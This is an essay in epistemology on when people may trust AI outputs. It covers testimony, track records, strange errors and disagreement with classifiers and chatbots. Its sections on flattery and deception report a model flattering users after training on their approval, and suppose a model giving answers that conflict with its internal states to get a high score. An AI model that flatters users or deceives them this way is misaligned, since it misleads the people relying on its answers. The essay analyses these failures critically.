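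Alternatively, the model may be rational in its own right. It can write valid proofs and find mistakes in other people's, which is at least some evidence that it can reason. But even if it can, the clarity of its answer doesn't show the tenant that reasoning produced it. A person who writes a clear paragraph about notice periods usually knows something about them, because people who don't would find it hard to write. A language model can write an equally clear paragraph whether or not it has learned the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of 100 people who know the rule could write such a paragraph, and only 10 of 100 who don't know it could. Then the paragraph is good evidence that its writer knows the rule. If a model could write one every time, whether or not it knew the rule, its paragraph would be no evidence that it did.

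This matters less for a claim like the one about "harm". If a model says the word changes meaning between a premise and the conclusion, the reader can check the text. Graham's worry about perception also has less force here, because finding an ambiguity doesn't require eyewitnesses. Burge thinks reasoning, unlike perception, has to be reliable in any rational being. But if the reader still can't see the shift after checking, and wonders whether to believe the claim anyway, he again needs to know whether reasoning produced the reply.

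What the hearer knows also matters. On Burge's account, an entitlement depends on a capacity that works reliably in normal conditions. Graham takes these to be the conditions in which the capacity developed, both in the species and in the individual. For understanding speech, normal conditions involve human speakers. The entitlement survives in abnormal conditions as long as the hearer has no reason to think them abnormal. So a tenant who mistakes the chatbot on her letting agent's website for a member of staff may keep her entitlement, even if the answer is wrong. If she knows that it is a chatbot, she has some reason to think that she has left the conditions in which taking people at their word worked. She can then no longer presume that the answer is true, though this doesn't make it likely to be false. The girl who grew up asking a chatbot her questions is a harder case, because chatbots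 were part of the conditions in which she learned to take others' word, but not of those in which the species did.

### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson's theory, which Foley rejected as a proof that our own beliefs are mostly true, starts from what it takes to understand someone. In a version by C. A. J. Coady, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interpreter is among Martians whose language nobody has translated. They make a certain sound when it rains, and she guesses that it means "rain". Her guess makes sense only if they mostly make the sound when it is raining. If she assumed they were usually wrong about their surroundings, she could never begin to interpret them. So any creature we can interpret must be largely right about what is around it.

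People understand nearly every sentence a chatbot produces, but that doesn't settle whether its answers deserve the benefit of the doubt. The interpreter came to understand the Martians by comparing what they said with the weather. Nobody had to do this with a chatbot. People read its word "rain" as meaning rain because it learned the word from people who use it that way.

The Martians' sounds were evidence of true belief because of what caused them. When someone standing in the street says that it's raining, he says it because of the rain. A language model may write "raining" after "take an umbrella, because it's" since that is how people tend to finish the sentence. Rain caused many of those people to write what they wrote, and perhaps that connection is close enough for the model's words to mean what ours do. But that wouldn't show that the model is right about whether it is raining now.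 The model learned from text to write as fluently as a speaker who is in touch with his surroundings, and it could do so without being in touch with any surroundings.

A model with a camera is in a better position, since an interpreter could hold up a cup and check the model's response. But Davidson's argument would still give the tenant little reason to trust the model's answer about rent. In a reply to Coady, Graham imagines people who are honest and understand each other perfectly, but whose failures of perception and memory leave them mostly wrong about anything beyond their immediate surroundings. An interpreter could understand them but shouldn't rely on them for directions. A model that correctly identifies cups on tables might likewise give wrong answers about rent.

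### Reid and the trust of children

Thomas Reid held that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them, and he thought it no accident that they are also naturally disposed to tell the truth. He didn't think trusting what people say needed an argument from the nature of reason or of language. David Hume had claimed that people believe reports only because they have seen that reports usually match the facts. Reid objected that trust would then grow with experience, when in fact it is strongest in young children and experience restrains it.

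Goslings follow the first large moving thing they see, which works because it is nearly always a goose. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga makes a similar point about the disposition Reid described, to believe what other people say. On his account, testimony counts as evidence only because humans are designed for an environment where speakers generally tell the truth. A chatbot triggers this disposition to believe but lacks the disposition to tell the truth that accompanies it in people. Many of its answers may still be true, but establishing whether it provides the kind of environment Plantinga describes requires evidence about chatbots, because facts about human nature can't settle it.

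Children are in a worse position than Reid's argument suggests, because a small child can't tell which of the things she hears are suspect. Sanford Goldberg argues that she can still gain knowledge from what people tell her, because reliable adults keep most falsehoods away from her or correct them. A child alone with a chatbot is just as inclined to believe what she is told, but no adult is there to catch false answers.

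### Sincerity, manner and flattery

The case of Anonymous left out sincerity, but someone reading an AI's answer has to ask what besides the truth may have shaped it.

A person's manner gives some guidance about whether they are being honest. Many liars get nervous and struggle to act normally, and these signs may have evolved along with our ability to notice them. An AI on a video call could have a steady gaze and a warm voice that had nothing to do with whether its answers were honest. Another reason to discount its manner is that people approve of those who seem honest, so training on people's approval can reward the signs of honesty whether or not it rewards honesty.

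One reply is that people lose little when they can't observe a speaker's manner, because most do only slightly better than chance when they use it to judge whether someone is lying. Another is that readers have long believed letters and encyclopedias without seeing the writer's face. That is true, but the writer usually had a reputation to lose, and an editor may have checked the work. A chatbot has no reputation apart from its maker's, and nobody reads most of its answers before the user does.

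A more interesting reply is that researchers can examine the computations behind an AI's answer, which nobody can do with a witness in court. Anthropic found that words such as "fake" became active inside Claude when its output voiced no suspicion, which suggests how this might work. If the method improves, it could reveal insincerity better than facial expressions do. For now it shows only part of what goes on in a model, and the tenant can't use it. So the argument about manner gives us reason to treat an AI's apparent honesty as poor evidence of honesty, but not to think the AI dishonest.

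Flattery is a reason to withhold the benefit of the doubt, at least on some questions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Graham's remarks on function suggest a way to describe what went wrong. He says things acquire their functions by having effects that explain why they are there. So if a model gives a certain kind of answer because users liked such answers, one function of those answers is to be liked.

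Flattery doesn't spoil all of a model's answers equally. Suppose readers submit 200 arguments, half of them sound, and a model judges four in five of them correctly. It approves 80 of the sound arguments and 20 of the unsound ones, so an argument that it approves has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. Now suppose that developers train it to please, and it replaces half of its criticisms with praise:

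| Of 200 arguments | Honest model | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and approved | 80 | 90 |
| Unsound and approved | 20 | 60 |
| Sound and rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Unsound and rejected | 80 | 40 |
| Chance that an approved argument is sound | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that a rejected argument is unsound | 80% | 80% |

Its praise is now worth much less, but its criticism is worth as much as before. This holds only if the model suppresses good and bad criticisms equally often. The reader whose argument about promises met with an objection can't easily put that down to flattery, although a model that guessed he wanted to hear criticism might have invented some to oblige him. He can reduce the problem by submitting the argument as someone else's and giving no hint of what he hopes to hear. (A model that gives way as soon as he contradicts it has a related fault.)

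Deception is harder to guard against than a model's tendency to agree with its user. Philosophers who deny that models have beliefs will also deny that models can lie, but a model could still give an answer that conflicts with what its internal states indicate. If it did so to obtain a high score or finish a task, users could not prevent this by hiding their own opinions from it.

Flattery and deception both bear on Burge's presumption of sincerity, which he says holds only when the hearer has no reason to suspect special interests. Someone who knows that users' approval shaped a model's answers has such a reason, especially when she has made clear which answer she wants. She has no similar reason to suspect Appel and Haken's program, because nobody rewarded it for reporting that a graph could be coloured.

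### Can an AI testify?

The tenant may say that the chatbot "told" her about the month's notice, but its output probably wasn't testimony as usually defined. As Bell notes, testimony in that sense requires an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack. Some philosophers change the concepts to fit AI. Ori Freiman has coined the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony, and Rico Hauswald revises the notion of an epistemic authority so that an AI can be one. Bell doubts that such revisions help much in deciding when people should rely on these outputs. That doubt seems fair, because the tenant learns nothing more about her rent by learning that the output counts as AI-testimony.

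The dispute matters more on the assurance view, defended by Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman. On this view, someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and invites you to trust her, which is different from offering you evidence. If they are right, and if an AI can't take responsibility for anything, then its answers can't give anyone this kind of reason to believe them. The answers can still be evidence, as a thermometer's reading is. Goldberg adds that a hearer who passes responsibility to a speaker may still have a duty to choose the speaker well, as a client does with a lawyer.

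Green goes further and argues that beliefs based on people's words are justified in much the same way as beliefs based on instruments. He thinks that if we treated a speaker as a sort of telescope, the explanation of why we may believe her would keep its structure. Critics reply that people can lie and telescopes can't. Green answers that someone can fix a false picture to the end of a telescope. The comparison suits the doctor's classifier. Its engineers chose the words "probable tumour" before it received her patient's scan, so nobody is vouching for the label on this scan, though it may still be right.

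Deference to an AI therefore doesn't require the system to assert anything, but the Acceptance Principle applies only to what someone presents as true. Graham pairs it with another of Burge's principles, that a person may take an apparent assertion as a real one unless she has reason not to. A tenant who thinks chatbots assert nothing has such a reason, so she can't rely on the Acceptance Principle. She has to find out how often the chatbot's answers are right, as she would with readings from an unfamiliar gauge.

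## Can a track record replace shared faculties?

People trust a thermometer, which doesn't feel warmth, because they have checked its readings against other signs of temperature and found them right, or assume that somebody has. A hospital can test the doctor's classifier the same way, by comparing its labels with biopsy results. If the two agree often enough, the doctor has a reason to believe the next label, and that reason doesn't depend on the classifier being like her.

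The reason comes from the classifier's track record, the share of checked questions it has answered correctly. An epistemic egoist can accept this reason because he requires only evidence of reliability. It also avoids Roxanne's mistake of checking her fuel gauge against itself, because the biopsies don't depend on the classifier.

### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. A large climate simulation is opaque to everyone, because nobody could check all its steps in a lifetime. If people had to check every step before believing a result, nobody could justifiably believe the simulation's predictions.

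Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, drop that requirement. They start from process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, which is not true of an unreliable machine that made one by luck. Under Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a simulation that is reliable in Goldman's sense, even if she can't follow its steps.

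Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Programmers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements. The second is robustness, which researchers test by seeing whether quite different models give the same result. The third is the history of methods that worked or failed in earlier programs. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

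Goldman doesn't require the researcher to have any reason to think the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek do require reasons. If she trusts a simulation because of a validation procedure, she needs reasons to trust that procedure, and so on down a chain. They admit they can't identify where the chain ends. In practice it presumably ends with somebody's eyes and memory, since somebody has to read the measurements. So people who rely on a track record still have to trust their own faculties, but they may not need the premise that the AI shares those faculties.

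In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. He sorts the evidence for reliability into three kinds: technical performance, such as accuracy on new data; scientific practice, such as whether the program's concepts fit what is known about the subject; and the social process in which other people debate and replicate the results. He writes that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet, and is "not merely a matter of track record".

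Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Durán gives the network's accuracy as about 95 per cent, though the score he cites measures how often a network ranks a photograph from one group above one from the other. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, which the network does not take into account.

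He is right about the conclusion, but arithmetic alone gives a reason to doubt the network's track record. Suppose the network correctly classifies 95 per cent of each group. In the collection, it would flag about 694 of the 730 people with a criminal record and 56 of the others, so about 93 per cent of its flags would be right. In a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a criminal record, it would flag 95 of them and 495 of the others. Only 16 per cent of its flags would be right, although the network hasn't changed.

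In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) asks, among other things, how justification passes from good methods to an output, and whether anyone can establish that a machine is reliable without considering its internal features. The question about methods seems especially hard for Durán's broader list of evidence. A careful team with good data can still train a bad classifier. The team's care therefore supports the classifier's next label only if classifiers from careful teams have usually turned out well, which is again a claim about track records, this time those of many classifiers.

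### How quickly a record outweighs a first impression

Suppose a hospital manager has a recently qualified doctor and an unfamiliar type of classifier to read scans, and has never seen either at work. He expects the doctor to be fairly good because he has known many doctors, but he has no idea what to expect of the classifier.

A Beta distribution represents this kind of uncertainty. It spreads a person's confidence over every possible rate of right answers, from 0 to 1, and its shape depends on two numbers, a and b. These work roughly like counts of right and wrong answers already seen. The manager's distribution for the doctor is Beta(8,2), so he expects her to be right 8/10 of the time. For the classifier it is Beta(1,1), which makes every rate equally likely and gives an expected rate of 1/2. As answers come in, he adds the right ones to a and the wrong ones to b:

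expected reliability = (a + right answers) / (a + b + all answers)

If both readers perform equally well, his expectations change as follows:

| Record so far | Doctor, Beta(8,2) | Classifier, Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 4 right out of 5 | 0.800 | 0.714 |
| 18 right out of 20 | 0.867 | 0.864 |
| 180 right out of 200 | 0.895 | 0.896 |

After twenty checked scans, the manager rates the classifier almost as highly as the doctor, so the track record has given him nearly all the grounds for trust that the shared-faculty premise was supposed to provide. After two hundred, he rates the classifier very slightly higher, because his firmer opinion of doctors in general holds down his estimate of this one.

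All these scans were of adults, and the hospital now starts to admit children. The record probably has some bearing on children's scans. If it had none, the manager would return to his starting estimates of 0.8 for the doctor and 0.5 for the classifier. Suppose he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the doctor's record carries over and a 50 per cent chance that the classifier's does. Averaging over both possibilities gives about 0.86 for the doctor (0.9 × 0.867 + 0.1 × 0.8) and 0.68 for the classifier (0.5 × 0.864 + 0.5 × 0.5). The doctor's lead is therefore about 0.18 on children's scans, compared with 0.003 on adults'.

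So similar faculties give us some reason to trust a stranger, and they also support extending that trust from questions on which a source has been tested to questions on which it hasn't. The manager can use the doctor's record with adults to judge how the doctor will do with children because he has watched other doctors make the same move. Since human faculties are similar, those doctors' results are evidence about this one. A longer record with adults would do little to replace that evidence.

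A defender of Foley shouldn't make too much of this. The manager's confidence rests on what he has seen of doctors, and he could get the same sort of evidence about machines. If he had watched fifty classifiers of this type move from adult patients to children and forty-five had stayed as accurate, he could use 90 per cent for the classifier too. He needs a group of similar sources, whether or not they are like him. But AI systems change quickly, so by the time he has seen fifty of one type, the hospital may be buying another.

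### A change of setting

If the hospital tests the classifier on a random sample of the scans it receives, and the next scan comes from the same stream, the record applies to that scan however different the classifier is from a human. Opinion polls work the same way, since a pollster with a fair sample of voters doesn't need to know how any of them think.

A track record stops being a reliable guide when the cases change. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight and destroyed itself. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) recounts that its guidance system ran software from the older Ariane 4. The software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the format meant to store it. The same software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently, and nobody had adequately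 checked whether the old code would work on it.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, is a less clear-cut case. According to Durán, it gave accurate results in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. This disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, and Durán notes reports that IBM had exaggerated the system's abilities. Even so, a hospital in Seoul could not assume from the American results that Watson would be as accurate there.

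Some changes affect a machine's performance but hardly affect people's. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues showed an image classifier pictures of vehicles in unusual positions. It had recognised an upright motor scooter with complete confidence, but it classified a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. It misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses. Newer classifiers may do better on scooters, but the older one's score on upright vehicles gave its testers no reason to suspect the problem.

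Durán treats reliability as conditional on the setting. A face-recognition system may be reliable as long as nobody covers their face, but when people put on surgical masks, its users should suspend trust until the old conditions return or engineers adapt the system. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, similarly says that users should withhold or reconsider deference when a question lies outside the system's validated domain.

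This is good advice for anyone who knows which conditions matter. People know from experience that fog impairs their sight, and they can assume it impairs other people's too. The doctor has no such experience of whatever impairs the classifier, which might be a scanner setting that changes the contrast too little for her to notice.

It can also be unclear where a domain ends. Suppose the tenant's chatbot has answered 100 legal questions, with these invented results:

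| Type of question | Asked | Right |
|---|---|---|
| What a clause in a lease means | 40 | 40 |
| General principles of law | 50 | 49 |
| Local rules on renting | 10 | 6 |
| All legal questions | 100 | 95 |

Her question is whether her landlord must give a month's notice before raising the rent. The chatbot's record is 95 per cent if this counts as a legal question, but 60 per cent, from only ten answers, if it counts as a question about local rules. Any answer belongs to many types, and a source may be reliable on some and unreliable on others. Philosophers who discuss reliabilism call this the generality problem. It arises for human lawyers too, but people have a rough idea of which questions go together for them. For example, they expect a lawyer who handles rent disputes in a city to know its notice periods.

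### Failures too rare to show up in tests

Even when the setting stays the same, a record gives little information about rare failures. Suppose the classifier reads 300 scans without a serious failure. If its true rate of serious failure were 1 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So 300 clean trials rule out rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. A hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year could still have almost 200 serious failures a year despite the clean test.

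As a rule of thumb, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n trials without a failure. To bring that limit down to 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Hospitals don't test doctors on 30,000 scans either. They know a great deal about what trained people with normal eyesight do, so they can rule out many bizarre failures without testing. A candidate who has read 300 scans correctly might still miss a small tumour, but the examiners don't worry that she will mistake a clear picture of a lung for one of a kidney. They have no comparable basis for ruling out bizarre failures in a new kind of machine.

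### Strange error

Humphreys argued that such failures refute reliabilism about neural networks. He imagined a man called Roger who labels photographs of cubes and is nearly always right, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought such an error, however rare, should destroy our confidence that Roger knows anything about cubes.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, develop the point for medicine. They imagine an oncologist who has been right in 950 of 1,000 judgments and a medical AI that has been right in 990. On a simple reliabilist view, the AI's judgment about whether a patient can have chemotherapy is better justified than the oncologist's. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that this follows, because the number of errors doesn't show what the errors are like. They argue that we can usually ignore this with human experts, because everyone knows what human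 mistakes are like from making them, but that someone has to find out what a machine's mistakes are like.

They call an error strange if it results from a feature of the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if the answer would strike people as radically wrong once they knew the truth. An engineer can produce such an error deliberately with an adversarial example, but it can also occur by accident. Their medical example is an AI that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses and, because of some obscure pattern, mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis. They doubt that an error can be radical when the only possible answers are yes and no. If they are right, the doctor's classifier can't make strange errors in their sense, though it can still miss a tumour that any student would see.

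Their argument needs some qualification. If the AI's rate of 990 in 1,000 really applies to the present patient, its judgment has a 99 per cent chance of being right before any second opinion, and the strangeness of its ten mistakes doesn't lower that chance. But their strangeness may well affect what the hospital should do. Suppose a colleague reviewing the oncologist's 50 errors would catch 45, because she knows where oncologists go wrong, but would catch only 2 of the AI's 10. She would then miss five of the oncologist's errors and eight of the AI's, even though the AI made far fewer.

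A strange error can also be evidence about what produced the right answers. Durán describes a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background. Such a classifier can have an excellent record if most of the wolves in the test photographs stand in snow and most of the huskies don't. Suppose it gets 95 out of 100 right, and the five mistakes are all huskies in snow. Its score is still high, but the mistakes show that it will misclassify nearly every husky photographed in snow. Roger's hippopotamus might matter for the same reason. It suggests that he has been recognising cubes by something other than their shape, and nobody can predict when that method will fail again.

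In his reply to Humphreys, Durán separates random errors from systematic ones. If a program makes an egregious error and doesn't repeat it when rerun under similar conditions, the users were unlucky and may keep trusting it. If the error recurs, something is wrong with the program or with the evidence for its reliability. This test works for temporary computer faults, but not much else. A classifier normally gives the same scan the same score every time, so its strange errors will recur and count as systematic.

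Durán would handle systematic errors by having users replace faulty evidence of reliability when better evidence becomes available, and by relying on expert debate to discover what everyone has overlooked. One of his cases is NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse. It flagged a woman because the prescriptions for her pets were in her name. Durán's rules would let her doctors correct their view of the system once somebody had noticed the pets, but would give them no way to foresee the problem. He also objects that Humphreys asks for more assurance than any theory of knowledge could give. This seems right, since hardly any expert would count as reliable if one terrible mistake outweighed the rest of a career.

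Humphreys suggested limiting how strange a system's errors can be. A scientific community would agree on a measure of how far a wrong answer is from the truth and accept only systems whose errors never exceed some threshold. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite set of tests can establish that a system will never exceed the threshold. They also argue that a strict threshold might lead hospitals to reject an accurate system with a few strange errors in favour of one that makes more mistakes of a familiar type. The second system would misdiagnose more patients, and a hospital could justify choosing it only if its staff caught enough of the familiar mistakes.

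### How well people predict where a model will succeed

People routinely trust a source on new questions because of its record on earlier ones, and most chatbot users do this without any statistics. A tenant who gets a good explanation of a difficult clause in her lease will probably ask the same chatbot about her deposit.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people judged where else a model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong. These judgments followed consistent patterns that a program could learn to predict, but the models' actual successes didn't always fit those patterns. When mistakes have serious consequences, they found, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a less capable one on the questions people choose to give it.

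That sounds paradoxical, but some invented numbers show how it can happen:

| Of 100 questions | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| It would get right | 60 | 80 |
| People give it | 50 | 90 |
| Right among those | 48 | 75 |
| Wrong among those | 2 | 15 |

People notice that the more capable model is impressive and use it for nearly everything, including many questions it gets wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, it still beats the less capable model by 60 points to 46. If a mistake loses ten points, the more capable model scores −75 and the less capable one scores 28.

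The GPT-4 result may not hold for current systems, because GPT-4 is an old model and the result depended on how well people's expectations fit particular systems. Other experiments also give grounds for caution. Chiang and Yin reported in 2021 that people relied more on a program that predicted house prices when the houses were of a type it had not learned from, even though its predictions were worse for those houses. In 2025 Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated how often the models' answers were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. On the grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues used in 2026, how hard people found a puzzle only weakly predicted whether the models would fail it.

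Generalising from a few good answers works with people but may not work with a chatbot. Without this shortcut, a user can learn where a model does well only by testing it on each kind of question that matters to her, and she will seldom have the time or the correct answers to check it against.

### Answers that come with a proof

Sometimes a person can check an answer directly, and then the track record of whatever produced it doesn't matter. If a chatbot gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm this by multiplying them, without knowing how reliable the chatbot is at arithmetic or whether it guessed. The chatbot has still been useful, because finding the factors takes longer than checking them.

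Mathematicians can now check much longer arguments by writing them in Lean, a language precise enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step against fixed rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a professor or from a system whose methods nobody understands. Appel and Haken asked their readers to trust a program that had worked through the cases of the four colour theorem. Readers of a Lean proof have to trust the kernel instead, which many people have examined and used on other proofs.

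In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model and discussed them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so a mathematician has to check those arguments herself or rely on the model's track record.

People also need to check that the formal conclusion of a Lean proof means the same thing as the English claim in the manuscript, because the kernel verifies only that the conclusion follows from certain definitions and assumptions. If someone has defined a term too narrowly, a flawless proof may establish much less than the title suggests. Catching this requires understanding the subject, but reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

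It would be reasonable to treat the checked manuscripts as a track record for the unchecked ones if somebody had picked at random which results to put into Lean and reported every failure. If people or the model formalised whichever results were easiest, the unchecked ones are probably harder or of a different kind, and the record may not apply to them.

Outside mathematics, an answer rarely comes with a complete proof, and no kernel can check an answer to a question such as whether promises to the dead bind anyone. But part of an answer may still be checkable. The tenant can ask the chatbot to quote the clause about rent increases and then look for it in her lease. If she finds it, she no longer has to take the chatbot's word for what the lease says, so by Matheson's definition she isn't deferring about that. She still can't tell from the lease whether some local rule overrides the clause,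 and the chatbot has been right about local rules six times out of ten.

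## What should one believe when an AI disagrees?

A person can use a source's track record to decide how far to trust it when she has no answer of her own. But the doctor had firmly judged the shadow to be an old scar before the classifier labelled it "probable tumour", so she would have to defer strongly to accept the label. Philosophers have been asking since the early 2000s what people should do when they disagree with each other in this way. Their answers can apply to AI if "disagree" means only that a system's output conflicts with what someone believes.

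### Two friends and a restaurant bill

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, a calculator showed each of them to be right equally often. Neither is tired or drunk tonight. Even philosophers who reject Christensen's general view usually accept that the first friend should become much less confident of $43 and about equally confident of $45.

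The friends are epistemic peers, which means that before the dispute each thought the other as likely to be right as he was. On conciliatory views, peers who disagree should each move their confidence a good deal towards the other's view. The best-known version gives both opinions equal weight, so if one peer is 70 per cent sure of something and the other is 30 per cent sure, both should move to 50. Steadfast views allow people to keep their original confidence, at least in many cases.

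Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 20 per cent. One person reads it correctly, while her peer misreads it and arrives at 80. If both move to 50, the view seems to treat them as equally reasonable. Christensen replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and can't be expected to correct every other mistake. The peer's new belief is still faulty because he ignores what the original evidence supports. The person who read that evidence correctly now has some misleading evidence as well, and she is not unreasonable to take it into account. So the doctor may be right to lose confidence even if the shadow is a scar and she read the scan perfectly.

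Christensen uses the example of a drug trial to explain why even someone who has reasoned well should be less confident when a peer disagrees. A volunteer has a 50 per cent chance of having taken a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, rather than a placebo. His algebra seems clear to him, but it would seem just as clear if he had taken the drug, so he should trust it less. Someone else working on the same problem can ignore whether he took the drug. A peer's disagreement is similar evidence, because it suggests to one particular person that her own reasoning may have gone wrong.

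Fabienne Peter explains the pressure to conciliate differently, as something people who deliberate together owe each other. In *Conciliation without Command*, Chaturvedi and Kashyap say that on her view, a peer's claim works more like a legitimate demand than like information. If that were the whole explanation, nobody would have to conciliate with a classifier, which has no standing to demand anything. But Chaturvedi and Kashyap argue that people also have reason to conciliate with absent peers, who can demand nothing of them, and the volunteer should lose confidence although no one has asked him to. They conclude that disagreement matters as evidence, and if they are right, disagreement from a machine can matter too.

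### The independence principle

The two camps mainly disagree about what a person may rely on when she judges the reliability of someone who disagrees with her. Christensen argues that when she decides how much someone's opinion about a claim should move her, she should not rely on the reasoning that led to her own opinion about it. He calls this principle Independence.

The principle forbids the doctor to argue that because the shadow is a scar and the classifier called it a tumour, she can safely ignore the classifier's mistake. That argument would let her dismiss any source that disagreed with her, even a thousand better doctors. Adam Elga adds that a person who favours her own side in every dispute will seem to collect evidence that she is the better judge. If the doctor assumes she is probably right in each of a hundred disputes with the classifier, she will conclude that she is the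 better reader without having seen a single biopsy.

Independence still lets her discount the label if the scan is blurred or comes from a make of scanner the classifier wasn't trained on. She may also take into account that she has seen last year's scan and the classifier has not. This is consistent with the principle, even though last year's scan is part of why she thinks the shadow is a scar. She can know that readers with an earlier scan do better than readers without one, without relying on what these two scans show.

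Some absurd disagreements seem to be counterexamples to Independence. Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who says that two and two do not make four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), Lackey thinks she may keep her belief and stop regarding him as a peer, because her belief was already so well justified and because she knows more about her own state of mind than about his. She can tell that she is sober and sincere, but he may be joking. Defenders of Independence can accept the second reason, because it doesn't depend on her view of the sum. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers further counterexamples and a revised principle meant to survive them, so philosophers may still have to adjust the wording.

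Drunkenness might explain a person's absurd answer, but it can't explain an AI's. The user can instead point to the known tendency of such systems to make odd mistakes despite their great ability. This explanation needs care, because a chess engine's best move can also look absurd to a good player. The fact that an answer looks wrong to a person is good evidence against it only if most of the system's answers that looked wrong to people turned out to be wrong. That may be true of a language model doing simple sums, but it is not true of a chess engine.

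### Foley on conflict

Foley's presumption of trust was meant for cases like the ferry, where the woman with Anonymous's list had no opinion. He thinks a person's own contrary opinion can defeat the presumption. The presumption came from self-trust, so it has little force against an opinion that rests on the same self-trust. In a 2001 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that "I am entitled to make what I can of the conflict", using the very faculties and opinions that others are challenging. On his view, a person has a reason to defer only if they have special information indicating that the other is better placed to know.

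Foley's rule seems too lenient to oneself when dealing with strangers. Suppose strangers are right about ferries 60 times in 100, and so is the woman. If she thinks the ferry runs and Anonymous thinks it doesn't, their opinions cancel each other and she should be 50 per cent confident that it runs. Foley could answer that she has special information because she knows the two rates, but then his rule applies only when she has no idea how she compares with the other person. As Chaturvedi and Kashyap note, Peter also denies that people may go further and rank their own faculties above others' just because they can't avoid using them.

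The doctor's case is simpler because the argument from self-trust gave her no presumption in favour of the classifier for her contrary opinion to defeat. The evidence against her opinion is the classifier's record, and a good record is the sort of special information that Foley allows. So Foley and the conciliatory philosophers can agree about the classifier, provided that somebody has tested it.

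They would disagree about a model that nobody has tested on the relevant subject. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* argues that two people whose moral intuitions simply clash should suspend judgment, but only because trusting one's own intuitions without proof commits one to giving other people's some trust by default. If so, a reader whose intuition about promises clashes with a language model's output doesn't have this reason to suspend judgment, because that commitment doesn't extend to the model. He may have other reasons, such as the objection about the word "harm", which he can examine. Elga doubts that people can identify peers at all in large moral disputes.

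### Can an AI be a peer?

Philosophers define peerhood in two ways. On one definition, peers are equal in the things that make a person likely to be right, such as evidence, intelligence and freedom from bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds background knowledge, time spent on the question, attentiveness and freedom from distraction. The other definition requires only that peers be equally likely to be right.

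An AI fits the first definition badly. The doctor and the classifier have different evidence, since she knows the patient smokes and it was trained on thousands of scans she has never seen. The classifier spends a fraction of a second on the question, which would be careless in a doctor but isn't a sign of carelessness in a program. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, think that "intelligence" and "freedom from bias" can hardly apply to AI without misrepresenting what these systems are.

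According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemic peers need not be equal on every factor, because an advantage in one can make up for a weakness in another. We can roughly weigh these factors when comparing people, since everyone has some idea of how a sleepless night affects a colleague's judgement. But nobody has a similar sense of how to weigh an AI's experience with a thousand more scans against a doctor's conversation with the patient.

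If peers are defined by their likelihood of being right, an AI can be a person's peer even though its faculties differ in kind. Opinions are then treated like thermometer readings. If two equally reliable thermometers read 72 and 75, you shouldn't favour the first because you are holding it, and it doesn't matter whether one contains mercury and the other a circuit. By this definition, a diagnostic classifier can be a doctor's peer, inferior or superior, and a hospital can find out which by checking both against biopsies.

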